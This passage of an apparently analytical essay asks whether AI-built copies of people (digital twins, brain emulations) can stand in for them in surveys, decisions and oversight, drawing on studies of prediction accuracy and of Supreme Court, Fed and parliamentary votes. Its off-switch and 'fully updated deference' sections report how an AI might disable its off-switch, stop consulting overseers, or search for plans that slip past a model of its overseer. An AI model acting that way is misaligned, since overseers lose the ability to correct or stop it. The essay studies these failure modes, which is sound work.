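Asking people the same questions again directly measures how inconsistent their answers are, but only two of the projects here did this with the questions they were predicting. Peng and colleagues varied both the model and the record. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did no better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1, and a summary one-tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. This could mean that the record lacked the information needed for better predictions, or that none of the models could find it. Because people weren't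 retested on the new questions, some of the shortfall in accuracy could also come from people changing their minds.

Di Cursi and colleagues also tested whether the models would fail even with accurate information about a person. They replaced the Facebook posts with the person's actual personality scores and asked each model to fill in the questionnaire to match, so a failure could not be due to gaps in the record. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, and it did best on extraversion and neuroticism. The three smaller models were too weak to imitate a person well, even when given the scores they had to match.

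Park and colleagues come closest to separating all three causes. Several of their comparisons bear on it:

- **Same record, better training.** The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0% with the interview and survey in its prompt, and 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants. At least six points of its original error were therefore the model's fault. Fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so the improvement depended on the personal records.
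- **Same model, more record.** Opus 5.5 scored 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the survey and 72.8% with both. Each record must have contained something useful that the other lacked.
- **Same model, less record.** Deleting a random 80% of each interview cost only 2.3 points. Much of what an interview reveals about survey answers seems to be present many times over.
- **Same record, more thought.** Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer made no difference.

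Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 improved the survey results by 4.1 points on average. The gain was almost as large for twins that had only demographics, which suggests that the newer model isn't much better at extracting information from interviews. If it were, the gain should have been much larger for twins that had an interview.

Some of the improvement probably came from the twins answering more consistently. GPT-4o twins gave the same answer 79% of the time when researchers asked them the same questions twice, and the Opus 5.5 twins were far more consistent. Inconsistent answers lower a twin's score. After a statistical correction for inconsistency in both the twins and the people, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but this result gives little support to the idea that twins will keep improving as fast as AI does.

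A superintelligence could do better than current models. If people's two answers are independent, Opus 5.5 is between about 7 and 16 points short of a perfect predictor of habits on the survey. The fine-tuned model made up some of that shortfall using records researchers already have. By one estimate, people state the answers to about a tenth of the survey questions in their interviews, and the interviews give some basis for inferring another four-tenths. A much more capable system might find clues to the rest that current models miss. It would also have learned more about how people's attitudes go together, and could probably learn to imitate ignorance and bad judgement, since both can be observed.

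It is reasonable to expect a superintelligence with good records to predict people's answers to routine questions about the present nearly as well as they could themselves. The evidence that it could predict new kinds of decisions is much weaker. Detailed records barely improved accuracy in the 19 new studies and did not improve it in the games played for money, and no one knows how much a better model would help.

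Researchers could learn more by giving increasingly capable models longer records of the same people and asking the models to predict real choices that those people then face twice. They could then check whether the strongest models' lead grows as the records get longer. In the only comparison close to this test, between GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, the lead grew by 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

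## How close must a copy be to stand in for a person?

A twin that matches 73% of Anna's survey answers might be good enough for one job and dangerous in another. Researchers also use different tests, and a copy can pass one and fail another. Yudkowsky judges a copy by how much value people lose by using it, Christiano by whether a capable judge can tell it from the original, and Wang and colleagues by how many real answers it saves a researcher from collecting.

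### Losing almost no value

An adequate simulation, in Yudkowsky's sense, gives almost the same expected value as the real thing, whatever people wanted the real thing for. With V for the value of the result and ε for a loss small enough to ignore, that means

E[V | copy] ≥ E[V | original] − ε.

One way to judge a copy is to weigh each mistake by its cost. Suppose a model of Anna wrongly refuses 1% of payment requests, causing two euros' worth of inconvenience each time, and wrongly approves one request in 100,000, losing 40,000 euros each time. Averaged over all requests, the wrongful refusals cost two cents per request and the wrongful approvals cost forty. The approvals do twenty times as much damage, but they are so rare that a test with 10,000 requests would most likely miss them.

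A copy can be less accurate for surveys, since a wrong answer usually makes the results only slightly less precise. For complaints, a good program that knows nothing about Anna could be adequate, because most customers want their money back and don't mind who decides. Adequacy is also the right standard for years of deliberation about values, but nobody can calculate it in that case because the real Anna never did the deliberating.

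The definition also requires someone to know what matters. Yudkowsky points out that a brain could equally be seen as computing whether the number of synapse activations is odd or even. Nobody would mind if a copy got that wrong, but the physics alone doesn't show that it's unimportant. He hoped for a stricter standard, "faithfulness", that an AI could apply without understanding human values. It would forbid some harmless changes along with the harmful ones, but it would be easier to specify than a rule that depends on which changes matter.

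### Fooling an equally able judge

Christiano's standard, which he proposed in a reply to Yudkowsky, sets two equally competent systems against each other. One, the modeller, produces answers meant to pass for Anna's. The other, the distinguisher, is given answers from either Anna or the modeller and has to tell which. The modeller succeeds if the distinguisher can't do much better than guessing.

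For a single answer, the best possible distinguisher is right with probability

½ + d/2,

where d is half the sum of the differences between Anna's probabilities and the model's. If Anna refunds 70% of a certain kind of bill and the model refunds 71%, d is 0.01 and the distinguisher is right 50.5% of the time. To be right 95% of the time it would need about 23,000 replies, or two years of complaints at thirty a day.

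That is a demanding test of Anna's everyday habits, many of which are irrelevant to the job. A model that never makes typing errors would fail at once, even though the difference wouldn't matter to customers. But a model that matches Anna except on one kind of payment, where a mistake would be ruinous, would pass almost any test made of ordinary requests if that payment comes up only once in a million requests.

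The remedy is to let the distinguisher choose the questions and search for the ruinous payment. Christiano wanted it to learn to detect the differences that matter, and thought this was probably easy for a powerful AI when the difference is really important. He expected Yudkowsky to say that this was far too hard to rely on. He also considered giving the distinguisher measurements from inside the simulated brain, but doubted that they would help much.

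A twin that passed when the distinguisher could ask any question would be good enough for nearly any survey. Today's twins would fail quickly, since nearly all of them know how many African countries are in the United Nations and most people don't. A twin could be good enough for complaints without passing. For approvals, passing is enough only if the distinguisher tries the strange proposals that a powerful AI might make. The standard can't be applied directly to thirty years of reflection, because there are no answers from the real Anna to show the distinguisher.

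### Saving real answers

Wang and colleagues use a narrower standard, which researchers can already test. Suppose a study needs N₀ people to answer a question to reach a certain precision. Twins have "statistical substitutability" for that question and study if the researcher can ask only n of those people, fill in with twins, and get an equally precise estimate that is still an estimate of what people think.

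The method never treats a twin's answer as a person's. To estimate an average, the researcher collects answers from n people, gets answers from their twins, and gets more answers from the twins of N other people. The estimate is

λ × (average answer of the N twins) + average over the n people of (person's answer − λ × own twin's answer),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the twins get. If every twin answers one point too high, the first part comes out too high by λ and the second too low by the same amount, so the error cancels. What the twins contribute is information about who answers higher or lower than others. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their own twins' answers, the twins can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most

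ρ² / (1 + n/N).

With many twins, the share of participants saved approaches ρ². A correlation of 0.2 therefore saves at most 4%, so a study that needs 100 people without twins still needs at least 96 with them. Replacing a tenth of the participants requires a correlation above 0.32, and replacing half requires one above 0.71.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments with the twins that Toubia and colleagues had built. Each experiment compared two groups who saw different versions of a question. A twin gets no credit here for knowing that the versions produce different answers, only for predicting who answers unusually within a group. Four of the results show how little the two abilities have to do with each other:

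| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within groups | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same choice described as a gain or a loss) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
| Price to sell or to buy the same thing | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Proportion dominance (reacting to shares more than to numbers) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Sunk cost (carrying on because of money already spent) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

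Effects are measured in units of the ordinary variation within a group. In the framing experiment, the twins as a group behaved much like people but gave no useful information about which people would differ from the rest. In the proportion experiment, the twins' average effect had the wrong sign, yet they were the most useful of all, because the method corrects errors that the twins share. So behaving like people is neither necessary nor sufficient for standing in for them.

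The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028. Wang and colleagues removed a tenth of the human answers from each experiment 500 times, and the twins never made up for the loss. With much smaller studies they occasionally did, but in at most 18% of attempts.

The twins' records may have had little to do with those experiments, so Wang and colleagues tried a study of how badly Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's hostility, where knowing someone's party ought to help. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, and no model's potential saving was above 6.9%, even on favourable assumptions. Using answers from 500 real people cut the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's results and the original human ones from 47 points to 3.5, but it couldn't help the model predict which people would differ from the average.

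This standard was made for surveys and doesn't settle whether a copy may run the café. We can still use the idea behind it to ask how many decisions Anna could hand over without mistakes becoming more common. But we can't be as lenient about shared errors as the standard is, because a stand-in that acts alone has no fresh human answers to correct them with.

### Small errors that all point the same way

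In Yudkowsky's example of a bad copy, a tiny, systematic error in modelling serotonin turns the person into a psychopath. Simple arithmetic shows that such an error can matter more than larger random ones.

Suppose a million synapses each release one unit of serotonin, and the model is off by about 1% at each of them, at random. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 units. If every synapse instead releases 0.01% too much, each error is a hundred times smaller, but together they come to 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 units. Independent errors of size σ at n synapses add up to about σ√n, while errors of size b in the same direction add up to bn. With enough synapses, the errors in the same direction have the larger total, however small b is.

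A modeller can't tell whether errors are harmless by checking neurons one at a time. Even a change to each neuron no bigger than adding a single phonon, the smallest possible vibration in a material, could matter if all the changes pushed something like aggression in the same direction.

Digital twins have the same problem in their opinions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that, besides knowing too much, they tend to lean both "pro-human" and "pro-technology". Averaging the answers of a thousand such twins doesn't remove the lean. A survey researcher can measure it and subtract it, but a lean towards technology is a concern when the twins' job is to decide whether to approve an AI's plans.

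Random errors can also become one-directional when somebody picks the option with the highest rating. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 equally good plans, and a model of Anna rates each with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. The highest-rated plan will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, even though the model is unbiased, because the top plan is the one with the largest error in its favour. A larger or cleverer search would find plans that are overrated by more.

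### The argument about predicted overseers

An AI that consults people about every decision is too slow for overseers who want quick decisions. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes Christiano's proposal for an AI that consults a person very rarely. Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and it asks the overseer only if the coin comes up heads. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the overseer would say if asked.

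A system that makes a million decisions a day would then ask Anna about ten of them. She could spend an hour on each, which would be impossible in the real-time arrangement, so the system would predict her considered judgement instead of her hurried one. Answering the occasional real question keeps her in practice and gives the predictor something definite to predict. According to Arbital, if the predictor is very good, every failure is either a wrong prediction or one that would also have happened with the real overseer.

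Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at the end of 2015. They started from what they called a genie, an AI that carries out limited tasks on human orders. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one reason such an AI might be easier to make safe is that it can ask its user questions before and during a task. Christiano imagined a genie that is safe when people really do answer, and a "pseudo-genie" that mostly predicts their answers. He made two claims:

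- **The weak claim.** The pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed as well.
- **The strong claim.** If the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction has to be one that looks obviously and badly wrong.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, provided that "good enough prediction" means accurate, not just reasonable given past data. He added that people who haven't lived through the rounds the system imagined must still react as they would if they had. If the system asks Anna about round 100, she has no memory of the previous 99, and a worry that would have been growing since round 20 may not occur to her.

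He doubted the strong claim. Suppose there is something important that Anna would say in about one round out of 100, such as "stop, why are we doing any of this?" In each round the most likely prediction is that she won't say it, and that prediction is right 99% of the time. A system that always acts on the most likely prediction will therefore never hear the objection. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the real Anna says it at least once in 100 rounds is

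1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

No single prediction looks like a blunder, but together they remove the objection.

The obvious fix is to sample a response from the probabilities the system assigns, instead of always taking the most likely one. Anna's copy then objects in 1% of rounds and has the same 63% chance as the real Anna of speaking up at least once. This makes it a much better overseer, even though the share of rounds in which it matches her falls from 99% to 98%.

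Sampling works only if the system's 1% estimate is right. A system that estimates the chance at 0.1% will look just as accurate in most tests, yet its imagined Anna has only a 10% chance of objecting within 100 rounds. To be 95% confident that the real Anna objects less than 1% of the time, a tester would need to see her go about 300 rounds in a row without objecting. This would take a lot of her time and would test only one kind of objection to one kind of plan.

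The samples also have to be related to each other in the right way. Yudkowsky describes a plan that goes through ten checks from different angles, where the human might miss any one of them but usually catches the problem somewhere. Say Anna has a 30% chance at each check. If her chances are independent, she catches the problem with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, while the most likely prediction is that she misses it all ten times. But if she either understands the problem or doesn't, and so passes or fails all ten checks together, her real chance is only 30%. A system that samples each check separately would then report a far more careful Anna than the one who exists. (Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely, because he expected real people's misses to be correlated, so that the real genie would probably fail somewhere too.)

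He expected Christiano to answer that someone who has kept quiet for 99 rounds is very likely to speak in the last one, so omitting the objection then would be a large, visible error. That may be true of a person whose patience is running out, but the answer doesn't help if there is no last round and things get slightly worse over a million rounds.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples describes a mistake that no amount of sampling would fix. A person can see into ten barrels, but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts that the person will say "red" again. The person finds this absurd, since red is nothing like white, but it's a sensible guess for anyone who has only the first nine answers.

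The barrels represent questions about values that earlier answers don't settle. Anna might approve nine ways of saving money on suppliers and be horrified by the tenth, for a reason that had never come up. A more intelligent AI might notice that her earlier answers don't settle the tenth case, and ask her. But it would have to recognise that the tenth case is different, and all ten may look alike to it.

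Christiano also argued that most wrong predictions are harmless. He did not expect the pseudo-genie to predict that he would give instructions that foreseeably led to his death, and even a crude model of a person is enough to avoid that mistake. He also thought that a classifier trained to spot instructions with even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection would catch most of the bad ones. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar argument about AIs trained to imitate people. No human has ever taken control of humanity and then let it die out, so an AI that did this would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to distinguish from a human.

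That is a good reason to think a flawed copy of Anna won't exterminate anyone on its own initiative, but it is less reassuring when another system searches for plans the copy will approve. Christiano conceded that his classifier might fail if plans were optimised to get past it, though he thought this should never happen in a sensible design. Yudkowsky suspected that it would happen, and that the search would find a proposal the real person would also approve by mistake, so even a perfect prediction would lead to disaster. They agreed about what good predictions would imply, but disagreed about whether the AIs people ought to build would have them when it mattered most.

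### Would an AI that can predict people still ask them?

One argument for expecting AIs to consult people is the off-switch game, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits to Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. An AI that is unsure what its user wants can act, do nothing, or let the user decide. If U is how much the user would value the action, and the user decides correctly, these options are worth

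E[U], 0 and E[max(U, 0)].

Asking is never worth less than the other options. Suppose a payment has a 60% chance of being worth 100 euros to Anna and a 40% chance of costing her 100. Paying without asking is worth 20 euros on average, while asking first is worth 60 because she blocks the bad payments.

A good model of Anna can remove the AI's reason to ask her. If the AI can predict her decision correctly 99% of the time, whichever way she decides, acting on the prediction is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 100 = 59 euros. Asking her is worth only one euro more, so if her time costs more than that, the AI has no reason to disturb her. An accurate copy also gives the AI another source of the information it would get from Anna. According to *The Veto Variable*, the original paper warned that an AI with such a source might prefer to disable its off-switch, learn, and decide afterwards.

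The user's mistakes also reduce the value of asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an AI never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human isn't, the AI leaves the switch working only if it is still uncertain about what the human wants, and even then it may disable it.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the general problem "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that was supposed to learn human values but ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to learn from people. But it can find out that the colour is red and then make red paperclips, and it achieves its goal better if nobody turns it off in the meantime.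 Its uncertainty therefore gives it no lasting reason to obey people.

Russell objected that this AI started out certain that people wanted paperclips, which no sensible designer would allow. He argued that an AI that gave some probability to the truth would be cautious, ask permission and keep learning. If its final model of human values were wrong by only 0.1%, he added, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself before then. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

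The danger with a stand-in is that the AI will trust it too much. An AI that believes its copy of Anna is accurate expects to learn nothing by asking her, so it stops asking. That does no harm if the copy is accurate, but if the copy is wrong about the tenth barrel, the AI stops asking just when her answer would be most valuable. Christiano's biased coin helps because it triggers questions whether or not the AI expects to learn anything. But an AI that expects to learn nothing has no reason of its own to keep flipping the coin, so something else in its design has to make it do so.

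### Roles that accuracy can't fill

People ask Anna for permission partly to find out what she thinks and partly because the decision is hers. An accurate copy of her can help only with finding out what she thinks.

Medicine has the most developed version of this distinction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that doctors should be guided by what an adult patient wants if the patient is able to decide. A surgeon who is 99.9% sure that Anna would agree to a knee operation still has to ask her. Asking lets Anna raise a worry, change her mind, or refuse for no good reason.

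When a patient can't decide, many countries require a relative or other surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen. This "substituted judgment" combines a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) with a moral claim (others ought to act on the answer). Accuracy bears only on the factual question. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites evidence that human surrogates often guess wrong and find the task very stressful. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to help them with a predictor for the individual patient. Later papers describe it as a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other digital traces.

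Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model is unnecessary if the records show what the patient wanted, because people can read them, and misleading if they don't, because the model will produce something plausible anyway. This is the same problem as in the example of Anna's lake trip. The objection is a little too strong, because hints scattered over ten thousand messages can support a conclusion that isn't stated in any one of them, and a surrogate at the hospital won't have time to read them all. But the surrogate should be able to see which messages the conclusion is based on.

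Who gets the final say is a separate question. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) give the surrogates' view in the subtitle of *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They ...".

Anna can give others authority to act for her. She could sign a document that lets her copy pay any bill under 500 euros, and the supplier could then rely on its decisions. The copy's authority would come from her signature, not its accuracy. If she had instead appointed her nephew, who is wrong about her half the time, he would have the authority and a perfect copy would not. An emulation that turned out to be a person could presumably consent on its own behalf, for example to being switched off, but it couldn't consent to Anna's knee operation unless she had authorized it to.

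A program that predicted every one of a mayor's decisions would not hold the mayor's office. A mayor's signature counts because the mayor was elected under laws that give the office its power, and voters can remove a mayor whose decisions they oppose. A legislature could create a post for such a program, but the program's authority would come from the law, not from the accuracy of its predictions, and voters would need some way to hold someone responsible for its decisions.

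*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may skip these steps because simulating people is quicker than consulting them and meets less resistance. If a model predicts that a community would accept a policy, officials may treat the prediction as the community's acceptance. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people whom AI systems simulate usually cannot see, punish or correct the simulation, so they would often be unable to object.

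Whether a copy can approve an AI's plans depends on why the rule requires approval. If the designers wanted Anna's good judgement, an accurate copy might provide it, but if they wanted her to be able to say no, they need Anna or somebody she has appointed.

### How to check a copy

While Anna is alive and willing, a tester can compare her digital twin's answers with her own, as researchers already do with twins built to answer surveys. If the twin will approve requests, the tester should also have a capable AI search for requests that the twin would grant and Anna would not. The checks have to continue after the twin starts work, because both Anna and the requests will change, so some randomly chosen decisions should still go to her.

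A scan that destroys the brain makes testing the copy harder, since testers must collect all their data from the original first. Linssen and Koene recommend a large battery of tests. Some compare patterns of neural activity, and others compare memory, language, planning, dexterity, personal recollections and professional skill. The aim is for the copy to match the original rather than score well, so if Anna is dyslexic, her emulation should be too. Testers can also rerun the emulation with different technical settings. For instance, neurons may fire in step only because the program updates them too rarely, and this effect fades when the updates become more frequent.

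There is no agreed standard set of tests or passing scores, and Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient. They also expect people to change after uploading, because losing one's body is a radical change, so they suggest running the first tests immediately. If Anna's copy seems more anxious a month later, its brain model may be faulty, or the model may be good and the copy may be upset about what has happened to it.

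Behaviour over decades is the hardest to check. A faulty learning rule may have no visible effect on the first morning, and running the copy a thousand times faster doesn't help, because the tester must still wait thirty years to see how the original changes. Even then, the original's views might be only one set of many she could have reached, so comparing them with the copy's views would rule out only a copy that was badly wrong. With twins, a tester can at least look backwards, by giving a model Anna's emails up to 2016 and a description of what has happened to her since, then asking it what she thinks now. Testing an emulation this way would require a scan from 2016, and no such test exists for conclusions she would reach after 500 years.

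Testing may also do harm, because if an emulated brain is conscious, each test run may create a person and deleting the run may kill that person. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent an AI from checking its method on millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, which could create and then kill millions of people. A million such runs would add up to almost four months of experience.

He suggested checking only small pieces, such as neurons, synapses and perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small clusters of neurons), and inferring from them that the whole brain would work. But these local tests could miss the serotonin error, as Yudkowsky himself says. Testers can reduce the risk by measuring aggregates, such as the average amount of serotonin released in thousands of separate pieces, and looking for a consistent bias. This only catches the biases they think to look for, and they may have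 to run the whole brain to find the others.

Linssen and Koene find no agreement on what gives an emulation moral status. They warn that low-quality emulations could suffer from mental disorders that don't exist in nature, so the early failures would be the most likely to suffer. Testers could save a run instead of deleting it, stop when the copy asks them to, and get the original person's permission before the scan. But Anna's permission doesn't obviously cover what testers do to her copies. An overseer's copy raises the worst problem, because testers need to know how it responds to threats, lies and exhaustion, and the direct way to find out is to subject it to all three repeatedly.

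## From one person to a specific group

Anna is on the nine-member committee of her street's traders' association, which has to decide whether to close the street to cars on Saturdays. A superintelligence could model each member well and still mispredict the committee's decision, because the members respond to one another.

Some of what they respond to is history that nobody wrote down. Anna and the baker fell out over a late delivery years ago, and she has distrusted his ideas ever since, but the minutes show only how she voted. Nine people make 36 pairs, and any pair might have a story like this. (Emulations built from brain scans would contain both sides of the quarrel, but digital twins might contain neither.)

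The order in which people speak can matter too. Suppose the florist wants the closure, the chemist opposes it, and Anna is undecided and tends to agree with whoever spoke last. The three of them favour the closure by two to one if the florist speaks after the chemist, and oppose it by two to one if the order is reversed.

"Predicting the committee" can therefore mean at least four things:

- the members' average opinion, such as how many Saturdays a year they would like to close the street
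- the committee's decision
- each member's position
- the course of the deliberation, meaning who says what, who changes whose mind, and when

Suppose the committee votes five to four for the closure, and a model predicts that count but swaps Anna's vote with the baker's. The model gets the average and the decision right but is wrong about two people. This error doesn't matter to a driver who wants to know whether the street will be open, but it matters to someone who needs Anna's agreement to put a barrier outside her café.

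### Nine predictions at once

If the model predicts each of the nine members' votes correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all nine right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The 90% accuracy is a generous assumption, since the best digital twins so far match about 75% of a person's survey answers.

It does better on the decision, but how much better depends on how close the vote is. If the real vote is 9–0, the model gets the decision wrong only when it is wrong about at least five members, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. If the real vote is 5–4, one error among the five winners reverses the predicted result unless an error among the four losers cancels it. The predicted decision is right when the model makes at least as many errors about the losers as about the winners, and the probability of that is

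0.590 + 0.113 + 0.004 ≈ 71%,

where the terms cover zero, one and two errors about the winners.

Now suppose the model makes its mistakes about everyone at once. In one vote out of ten, it misinterprets the proposal and predicts all nine members' votes incorrectly, and the rest of the time it predicts all nine correctly. Its accuracy on each member is still 90%.

| Real vote | Right decision, independent errors | Right decision, shared errors |
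|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 7–2 | 98% | 90% |
| 6–3 | 91% | 90% |
| 5–4 | 71% | 90% |

When the model's errors are shared across members, it predicts one-sided votes less accurately and close votes more accurately. It also gets all nine members right 90% of the time instead of 39%.

Errors that all go in one direction can do more damage. Suppose a model never mistakes a yes for a no, but predicts "yes" for 18% of the people who will vote no. If the committee rejects the closure by five to four, the model gets 90% of the votes right on average. But it predicts the rejection only if it is right about all five opponents, which has a 0.82⁵, or 37%, chance of happening.

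Averages have a similar problem. If the model's error about each member has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error in the average of n members has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If a group has nine members and the errors about them are independent, the typical error in the group's average is a third of the typical error about one person. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is three-quarters, and adding more members hardly reduces it.

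### Nine justices

The US Supreme Court has nine named members who vote on the record, so forecasts of their votes can be checked. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of 83 legal specialists for the term that began in October 2002. The model had learned from 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It used six simple facts about each case, such as who was appealing and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The specialists could use any information they liked, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. The team posted every forecast online before the justices heard the arguments. A companion paper by the same team, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), gives the details.

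The model predicted 75% of the decisions correctly, and the specialists 59%. The specialists were slightly better on individual votes, though, predicting 67.9% correctly to the model's 66.7%. The specialists did badly on decisions largely because they were worst at predicting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often had the deciding vote.

Two of that term's cases were about whether the University of Michigan could consider race in admissions, one for its law school and one for its undergraduates. The two cases were identical on the six facts the model used, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to overturn the lower court in both. She did so only in the undergraduate case.

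Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested a model on nearly two centuries of decisions, training it for each term only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted 71.9% of the justices' votes and 70.2% of the Court's decisions. Guessing the most common result of the previous ten terms would have gotten 66.2% of votes and 67.5% of decisions right. The model's advantage shrank after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

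This model's results suggest that when it was wrong about one justice in a case, it was usually wrong about others too. If its errors were independent, many would cancel out, and 71.9% accuracy on the votes of nine justices would give about 92% accuracy on unanimous decisions and 57% on 5–4 ones. Its overall accuracy on decisions was 70%, which would require nearly two-thirds of them to be 5–4, and the real share is far smaller. This calculation is rough, partly because the Court hasn't always had nine members.

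A member's vote is much easier to predict when the rest of the group's votes are known. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on settling disputes with language models, reports that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83% of the justices' votes from the other eight votes in the same case and the Court's past voting, without considering what the cases were about. Their method needs eight of the nine votes first, so it isn't a forecast, but it might be a reasonable way to fill in for one absent member while the other eight remain.

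### Simulated central bankers and politicians

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates, and its twelve voting members have left a large public record. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the committee with the language model GPT-4o. Each simulated member recommends a rate based on a biography, the real member's recent speeches and the economic data available at the time. The members then discuss the economy, discuss the rate, and vote on the chair's proposal. In 91% of 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulation correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold rates. Always predicting no change would have been right 66% of the time.

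GPT-4o could have reproduced many of the answers from its training data. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly what had happened, it gave the correct decision for 97% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation doesn't rely on this recall, because its average error was 0.082 percentage points for meetings before the model's training cut-off in October 2023 and 0.091 for later ones. In addition, nine of its ten largest errors were for meetings whose results the model could recall.

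That is decent evidence about the size of the errors, but the simulation's record on direction since the cut-off is much less impressive. From September 2023, it predicted the direction correctly at 78% of 23 meetings. The committee left rates unchanged at 17 of them, so always predicting no change would have been right 74% of the time.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also made a few real forecasts. In April 2026 they recorded predictions of a rate cut that month and a rise in June, and both times the committee left rates unchanged. Their corrected program gets both decisions right, but they corrected it after making those predictions. Before the July meeting they forecast no change, which was right, since the next move was a rise in September, as Rogers (2026) mentions in *Fed issues hawkish pre-midterm October rate hold*.

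The discussion itself added nothing to the forecasts. When a voting formula combined the members' initial opinions without any conversation, it got the direction right 93% of the time. What the conversation changed was how much the members agreed. Without the round about the economy, or without the chair's opening, dissent rose by about 40%. (The overall amount of dissent isn't evidence of realism, because Kazinnik and Sinclair adjusted the simulation to match the historical rate.)

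This committee can be predicted without modeling any particular member. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used three generic types of central banker, and its best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. Always predicting no change would have been right for about nine. The inputs included market-implied odds, which already contain other people's forecasts. GPT-4o's training data also covered most of the 2023 meetings, so the model may have memorized their outcomes. Hou and colleagues discuss this risk but don't test for it.

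*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) instead modeled individuals, building personas of 17 named members from almost 25,000 extracts of speeches, testimony and transcripts. A simple classifier could tell which persona had written an answer 48% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. But sounding like the members is clearly different from predicting their decisions. An index built from these personas predicted only 69% of decisions from 2022 to 2025, against 47% for always choosing the most common outcome. Each persona received only material from before the meeting, although the underlying model could still have known about the earlier decisions. The meetings and inputs differ too much for a direct comparison with the three generic types.

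Members also change their positions. In the April 2026 simulation, Lisa Cook was among those who favoured lower rates. In October, the real Cook voted against holding rates steady because she wanted to raise them, as Gioino (2026) reports in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. The April model may still have been right about April, but a stand-in used from then on would have had to make the same change by October.

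Even real votes show only part of what members think. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) measures disagreement on the committee that members don't express in their votes, and finds that its correlation with formal dissent is only 0.23. A model could therefore match every vote and still miss most of the disagreement among members.

Legislatures offer many more votes to test. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members in 47 votes held in 2024. It used a version of Meta's Llama whose training data ended before the first of these votes. For each member, the model was given facts such as name, age, country and party, along with anonymous speeches about the proposal. The model scored 0.79 on a measure that balances the votes it misses against the ones it wrongly predicts. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting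 "for" scores 0.67. The model also correctly predicted the majority position of the Parliament's political groups 86% of the time.

The most useful fact about a member was their national party, so much of this accuracy came from knowledge of the institution. The model predicted too many votes in favour, almost never predicted an abstention, and did worst on the far left and far right. With no persona, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. Part of this bias towards "for" came from the speeches, about two-thirds of which were favourable. The bias disappeared when Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite.

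### When the models talk to each other

Testing a simulated discussion requires a record of real people discussing the same thing. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used 100 online groups that had worked on a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each participant's first answer to a language-model agent and let the agents talk. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, the humans all ended up with the same answer 51% of the time. The agents did so 85% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 96% when the model reasoned before answering.

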